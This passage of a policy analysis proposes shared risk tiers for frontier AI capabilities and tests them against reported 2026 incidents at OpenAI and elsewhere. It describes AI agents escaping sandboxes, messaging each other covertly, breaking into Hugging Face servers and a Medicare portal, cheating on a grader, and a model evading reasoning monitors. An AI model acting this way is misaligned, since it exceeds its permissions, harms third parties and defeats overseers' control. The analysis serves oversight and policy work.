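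O'Brien and colleagues suggested that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute or the Frontier Model Forum could lead this work if NIST doesn't. The Software Engineering Institute is the best qualified of the three to run the rating exercise, because it helped create SSVC and has published its disagreements before. But it has no authority to speak for governments, and the Chinese government may not accept an American institute. The network of AI safety institutes could run the same cases internationally, and China could rate the cases separately and compare results through its dialogue with the US.

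### Secrecy, competition law and liability

Much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities is secret, but parties can agree on most of a standard by rating invented cases instead, as the health officials did. Once the standard is in use, a developer can report that a model has crossed a threshold without revealing how. Someone must still check the claim, so each party would need to accept an evaluator who has full access but publishes only the result.

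Competition law is a serious obstacle. If the leading AI companies agree to delay their models, a court could treat this as rivals agreeing to restrict supply. A good motive might not protect them. In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. A voluntary agreement with the president doesn't exempt the companies from the law either.

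The antitrust risk depends on what developers agree to. Shared definitions and a shared duty to report are fairly safe because they don't restrict anyone's sales. A joint promise not to build more powerful systems until safeguards improve, as OpenAI proposes, is much riskier unless a government imposes it or a law allows it. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust damages, but it doesn't cover the companies that take part in them. Congress could solve the problem with a narrow exemption for safety thresholds that a public body has approved.

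Liability can discourage companies from rating their own models honestly, because a rating of "Act" could be used as evidence in a victim's lawsuit. Fear of liability can also make companies report too much. O'Brien and colleagues cited the US hotline for child sexual abuse material as a system that has had trouble managing the reports it receives.

Aviation has a good partial solution. Under a NASA-run reporting scheme, US pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. Lawmakers could similarly prevent anyone from using a capability report as evidence against the company that filed it. The protection should cover only the report, so a company that rates its model at the Act tier and then does nothing for a month should still be liable for that delay.

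### Rivalry

A company that restricts its model may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anews reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. Countries face the same problem. Bessent has said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead, so Chinese officials could easily suspect that an American threshold is meant to slow China down.

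*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes wouldn't require trust. That is right in principle, since countries have signed arms agreements with enemies they expected to cheat. But each side would need a way to check that the other had braked. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) says the current dialogue has no means of verification or enforcement, and compares the dialogue to the voluntary measures Washington and Moscow used during the Cold War to avoid dangerous misunderstandings.

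Measures like that need much less verification, because a country often benefits from giving a warning even if the other side gives none in return. If an American company's AI agents escaped and began attacking Chinese hospitals, the US government would want the Chinese government to know the attack wasn't deliberate. The two governments could therefore start by defining the incidents that require a call. A short list might include an AI agent attacking systems in the other country, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, and the discovery that a public model helps novices make a pathogen. The first two would be fairly easy to define. The third would require agreeing on a capability threshold, which would be a good first one to attempt because an epidemic would threaten both countries.

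### Unequal expertise and industry influence

Most governments can't test an advanced model. Twenty-seven countries joined the Seoul ministerial statement, but only ten, along with the EU, joined the statement on safety science. A country without specialists could approve definitions it can't apply. According to Al Bayan, Britain's plan includes sharing the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries so that they can assess models independently of the developers. Written cases would also help, because officials can learn from them before they have to handle a real finding.

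Companies will have the most expertise and the most to gain from weak rules. In the 1980s an American fire-safety association was to vote on approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings, in its electrical code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) that the steel makers were not immune from an antitrust claim, but the ruling came years after the vote.

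Keeping the companies out would be worse, because they know what their models can do and would have to carry out most of the actions. Company staff should instead supply evidence, help write the cases and rate them like everybody else, while governments and independent experts hold most of the votes on the final minimum. The organisers should publish each party's ratings so that outsiders can see whether one company always chooses the lowest tier. If the White House accord's meetings produce standards written by the six signatories alone, people will have good reason to doubt those standards.

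### Different tolerance of risk

Even well-informed and honest parties may disagree about how much danger is acceptable. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* (Goldberg), Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses why governments in poorer countries see the risks of AI differently from the few countries that lead its development. A country with too few doctors might lose more from a delayed medical model than a country with plenty, and its hospitals are less likely to get vetted access early.

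Two governments may agree that a capability has about a 0.5% chance per year of killing between 100 and 1,000 people, but still choose different responses. A common minimum allows for this, because the more cautious government can do more within its own borders.

That stops working when one country's decision exposes the others to risk. If a tolerant government lets a company publish a dangerous model's weights, a cautious government's stricter rules achieve little. The minimum therefore needs to be strictest for open-weight releases. Countries could agree, for example, that no developer will publish the weights of a model in the Attend or Act tier until every participating country's coordinator has had 30 days to object. Developers of open models would dislike the delay, and some governments would see the rule as a way for others to control their industries. Limiting it to the few models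 that reach those tiers would make it easier to accept, but only if the parties have first learned to agree on which models those are.

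## Testing the tiers on findings and incidents of 2026

This section tests the illustrative tree and ladder on real findings from 2026. The test favors the tree, because anyone applying it afterwards knows how each case ended. To limit that advantage, the tiers below rely as far as possible on what people at the responsible company had seen by each date. The US had no coordinator for capability findings, so most of the comparison is with what OpenAI did.

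### GPT-6 Astra

On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an unreleased model. (A Critical model can attack many well-defended systems without step-by-step guidance.)

OpenAI was still strengthening its safeguards for this internal model, so exposure was medium. The possible harm was in the top group, since a self-spreading attack on widely used software could cost more than $100 billion. The developer's tier is Attend if the model would help only skilled groups, and Act if it would also help novices, which was plausible for a model that might need so little guidance. Because the two cases lead to different tiers, the finding is provisionally classed as Attend.

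OpenAI did more than Attend requires. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says OpenAI was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. The company had also begun monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and promised to test the model with government agencies.

| Date | What happened | Developer's tier | Defenders' tier | How OpenAI's response compares |
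|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 August | OpenAI can't rule out Critical | Attend (provisional) | Attend | Stronger than required, and within a day |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | Attend (provisional) | Attend | Allowed, since Attend doesn't stop training |
| 1 September | OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient | Act | Attend | OpenAI plans a release without the outside agreement that Act requires |
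| 3 September | Selected organisations get access | Act | Attend | Allowed if OpenAI had vetted them |
| The days after | OpenAI plans access for paying customers and outside software developers | Act | Act, unless outside testers have confirmed the safeguards | Wider than Act allows |

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts gave the model a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, then supervised it without contributing any ideas. Astra broke out of a hardened browser after 29 hours. That version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, but Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

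Irregular, an outside security firm, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's tests and OpenAI's may have differed in the time allowed or the definition of "hardened". A working attack is stronger evidence than a failed test, so OpenAI was right to rely on its own result. The browser test also suggests that Astra would help novices, but the test can't replace a trial comparing novices with and without it.

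The tree therefore puts OpenAI in Act on 1 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), selected organisations got the model first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI limited the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers.

### Were Astra's safeguards good enough?

The restrictions greatly reduced how often Astra completed ordinary requests to write a demonstration exploit. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 92% of them with the settings for vetted defenders and 2.4% without those settings.

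Determined attackers are harder to stop. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker with five tries would have a 36% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has separate filters behind the refusals, so the actual chance of success should be lower, provided those filters work.

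OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, also admits that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

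Outsiders took part in the jailbreak testing, but OpenAI's own leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Under the ladder, independent testers and the coordinator would also have had to agree, so OpenAI would have had to restrict Astra to vetted users for longer. If the filters hold, that delay would have done little except give defenders more time.

Astra also shows a weakness in the tree. For a public model that helps novices do harm in the top group, changing "unconfirmed" safeguards to "confirmed" moves the developer's starting tier all the way from Act to Track. But honest analysts could disagree about whether outside jailbreak testing counts as confirmation. A real standard would have to specify who does the testing, what access they get and what they must conclude in writing.

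### Did OpenAI move the threshold?

OpenAI decided in August to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, just as its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, and that timing invites suspicion. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said it was tightening its standards as models grew more capable and wasn't simply reacting to the break-in.

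OpenAI defined Critical by the same two criteria in August and September 2026 as in the April 2025 text. But the response was still unfinished in August, when OpenAI was working out the safeguards that its framework's halt rule requires before development can continue.

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. The pause came after the Hugging Face break-in, so the halt rule was not the only reason for it. Strictly, the rule didn't apply in August, because "cannot rule out" is weaker than "reaches". When OpenAI later said that Astra had reached Critical, it also said that the safeguards were ready, so the rule never required a halt. OpenAI decides both when a model has reached the threshold and when the safeguards are good enough, and it can announce both on the same day.

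Mowshowitz regretted that the 2025 revision dropped the original framework's Low and Medium levels. Keeping them would not have helped in August, because Astra was between High and Critical for most of the month, and neither version had a level between those two.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during a test of their hacking skills. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages, get online and look for answers on other companies' systems. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

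An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible for the incident. The table combines Axios' account with the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Developer's tier | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Attend | Testing and training continued |
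| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents moving through the internal network | Act | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Agents have overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident | Act | Repaired the service, then restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Agents get back online and find exposed Hugging Face passwords | Act | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Act | Did not notice |
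| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | Act | Did not yet know of its own role |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and then to Hugging Face | Act | Began stopping the tests on the 19th and told Hugging Face after making the link on the 20th |

The May tier assumes that OpenAI already knew roughly how capable the model was. The model would help skilled groups, the damage would fall in the middle group of harms, and exposure was medium because the model's isolation had just failed.

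By 27 June the agents were moving through systems without permission, so the rule for unprompted harm applies. Exposure is high because the model had reached the internet and nobody had reliably stopped it. The result is Act whether harm is in the middle or top group. But an analyst who didn't know about the internet access in May would have set exposure to medium and, with harm in the middle group, stopped at Attend. The ladder's requirement to record a finding within seven days, where the next team will see it, would have been very important here.

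OpenAI began stopping the tests 22 days after the June alert. Under the ladder it would have had 24 hours to do so, which would have ended the activity about 13 days before the break-in began. OpenAI repaired the service and removed the exposed passwords, but the agents were online again by 8 July. The ladder would have kept the model in Act until outside testers agreed that it was contained.

### OpenAI's explanations

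OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. One team saw the problem in May, on-call staff saw part of it in June, and a third group dealt with the damage in July.

The company also explains the agents' behavior. Training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it.

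These explanations would help OpenAI design better tests, but they don't excuse the decision to continue on 27 June, because staff could have stopped the agents without knowing why they were moving through the network.

A better defence is that on-call staff see many alerts and can't stop research for each one. The break-even rule gives a rough idea of when to pause. Suppose pausing a test costs $100,000, a break-in does $20 million of damage, and the pause would prevent it. Pausing is then worthwhile if more than 1 in 200 alerts would otherwise end in a break-in. These figures are invented, but a pause is usually cheap and easy to reverse. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted in August follows this logic. It would probably have stopped the test on 27 June, provided the monitoring system gave the alert its highest priority.

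OpenAI says its own later tests indicate that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, but it had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. A tier that applies only to released models would not have covered the incident.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in but not the earlier decisions to carry on, so the public account of those decisions comes mainly from OpenAI.

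### The Medicare portal

On 18 June OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

| Date | What happened | Developer's tier | Who should have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Agents access the portal | At least Attend | OpenAI's monitoring staff |
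| August | OpenAI learns of the access | At least Attend | OpenAI's head of security, within 72 hours |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government | At least Attend | Australian officials, now that they know |

The rule for unprompted harm applies here too, and exposure is again high. Even if the possible harm were in the lowest group, the result would be Attend, and OpenAI would have to notify the coordinator within 72 hours of the finding. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out.

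More than half of the delay, at least 44 of the 84 days, passed before OpenAI knew. A stricter reporting deadline can't shorten that part, since such deadlines normally run from discovery. Only better monitoring or an earlier search of old records would have shortened it.

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company with that many cases may want to confirm each one before alarming a government, but it could send a short first notice within 72 hours and add details later, as the EU's Code of Practice expects for serious incidents.

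The case also reveals a gap in the ladder, which requires the developer to notify the coordinator but not the victim. The developer should notify both by the same deadline, because only the victim can check its own systems. OpenAI did this well with Hugging Face once it understood what had happened, but by then Hugging Face was already responding. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and learned that they no longer worked.

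### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI reacted much faster to the next escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded, using previously unknown flaws and errors in OpenAI's own set-up, and the company fixed what they found. It reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out routes that take more effort to exploit.

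If the research model was about as capable as Astra, the tree puts OpenAI in Act for this incident too, because an internal model with weak containment could help novices cause harm in the top group. The pause was the right action, but OpenAI based the restart on its own tests, and the ladder requires outside agreement. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses found in an earlier pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

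Also in September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This matches the ladder's rule in Attend that a developer must not widen access until outside testers confirm the safeguards. It is also the clearest case here of a company holding back a model before it had harmed anyone outside the company.

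### A capability that spreads

How much time a restriction gains depends on how soon other developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that two open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Both estimates are shorter than the eight months rivals took to catch up in the earlier example, which now looks optimistic.

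These lags give a forecast of when anyone might be able to download a model with skills similar to those of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. The forecast doesn't show that such a model has appeared.

| Date | What happened or was due | Defenders' tier | Who should have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives selected defenders access | Attend | A coordinator, by warning everyone else who was at risk |
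| 7 May | The ladder's 30 days for emergency plans run out | Attend | Operators of vulnerable systems |
| 10 June | CISA issues its directive with three-day patching deadlines | Attend | CISA, which acted 64 days after the announcement |
| 7 August | Open-weight models catch up, on a four-month lag | Attend, or Act once tests confirm it | A coordinator, by testing new open-weight models |
| 7 November | Open-weight models catch up, on a seven-month lag | The same | The same |
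| 7 December | Federal agencies must meet CISA's deadlines | The same | Federal agencies |

The agencies' deadlines for faster patching take effect eight months after the announcement, a month after even the later forecast for an open-weight equivalent. If the forecast is right, attackers could have had such a model before agencies had to patch faster. CISA did move quickly by government standards, though, and its directive wasn't a response to this one model.

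The forecast could be wrong in either direction. A lag measured across many tasks may not apply to one sudden jump in exploit writing, and developers of open-weight models may take longer to copy a model they can't use. But a stolen model would remove the lag. In its August report on the break-in, OpenAI predicted that many outside models, including open-source ones, would "soon reach comparable capabilities".

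Defenders shouldn't move to Act just because a forecast date arrives, since the threat may not exist yet. The coordinator should use the date to schedule tests of each leading open-weight model, starting about a month before it. For Astra, released on 3 September, the same lags give a period from early January to early April 2027.

The ladder's deadlines also look too long. A developer in Attend has 120 days to finish its safeguards. Counted from 7 April, that period ends on 5 August, two days before the four-month forecast, so a developer that used all of it would finish its filters just as attackers gained a model without any. For capabilities that spread this fast, 60 days would be a better limit, and defenders' long-term fixes should have a deadline of about four months.

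### Signs that a tier system is failing

Late notification is the easiest fault to measure. For each incident, a developer can record the time from the event to its discovery and the time from discovery to the first notice. This separates delays caused by poor monitoring from those caused by slow reporting. If victims or journalists regularly learn of incidents before the developer does, the developer is taking too long to discover them.

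Outsiders can check whether a company moved a threshold after crossing it by comparing the date of the test result with the date of the rule the company applied to it. Companies should be allowed to change their thresholds, since new evidence can justify it, but they should apply both the old and the new text to any finding that is still open and publish both results. If the new text gives a lower tier, someone outside the company should have to approve it. OpenAI's August changes would probably pass this test because they mostly added requirements.

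It is harder for outsiders to tell when a tier has no owner, since every company has a chart showing who is in charge. A practical check is to ask, after a serious alert, who had the authority to stop the work and what that person knew at the time. At OpenAI, the on-call staff could apparently have stopped the June test, but the people who knew about the earlier warnings were elsewhere in the company. Drills would reveal such gaps sooner. Managers could plant a false warning with one team and see whether it reaches the person who can act on it.

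When companies wait for harm before searching their records, their discoveries tend to cluster after a public disaster. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Some of the evidence was presumably in their records already, and the attack gave them a reason to look. Regular searches of old test records, perhaps every three months, would find such cases without waiting for someone else's accident. Late disclosure is still better than none, and regulators who punish every late discovery would discourage companies from searching.
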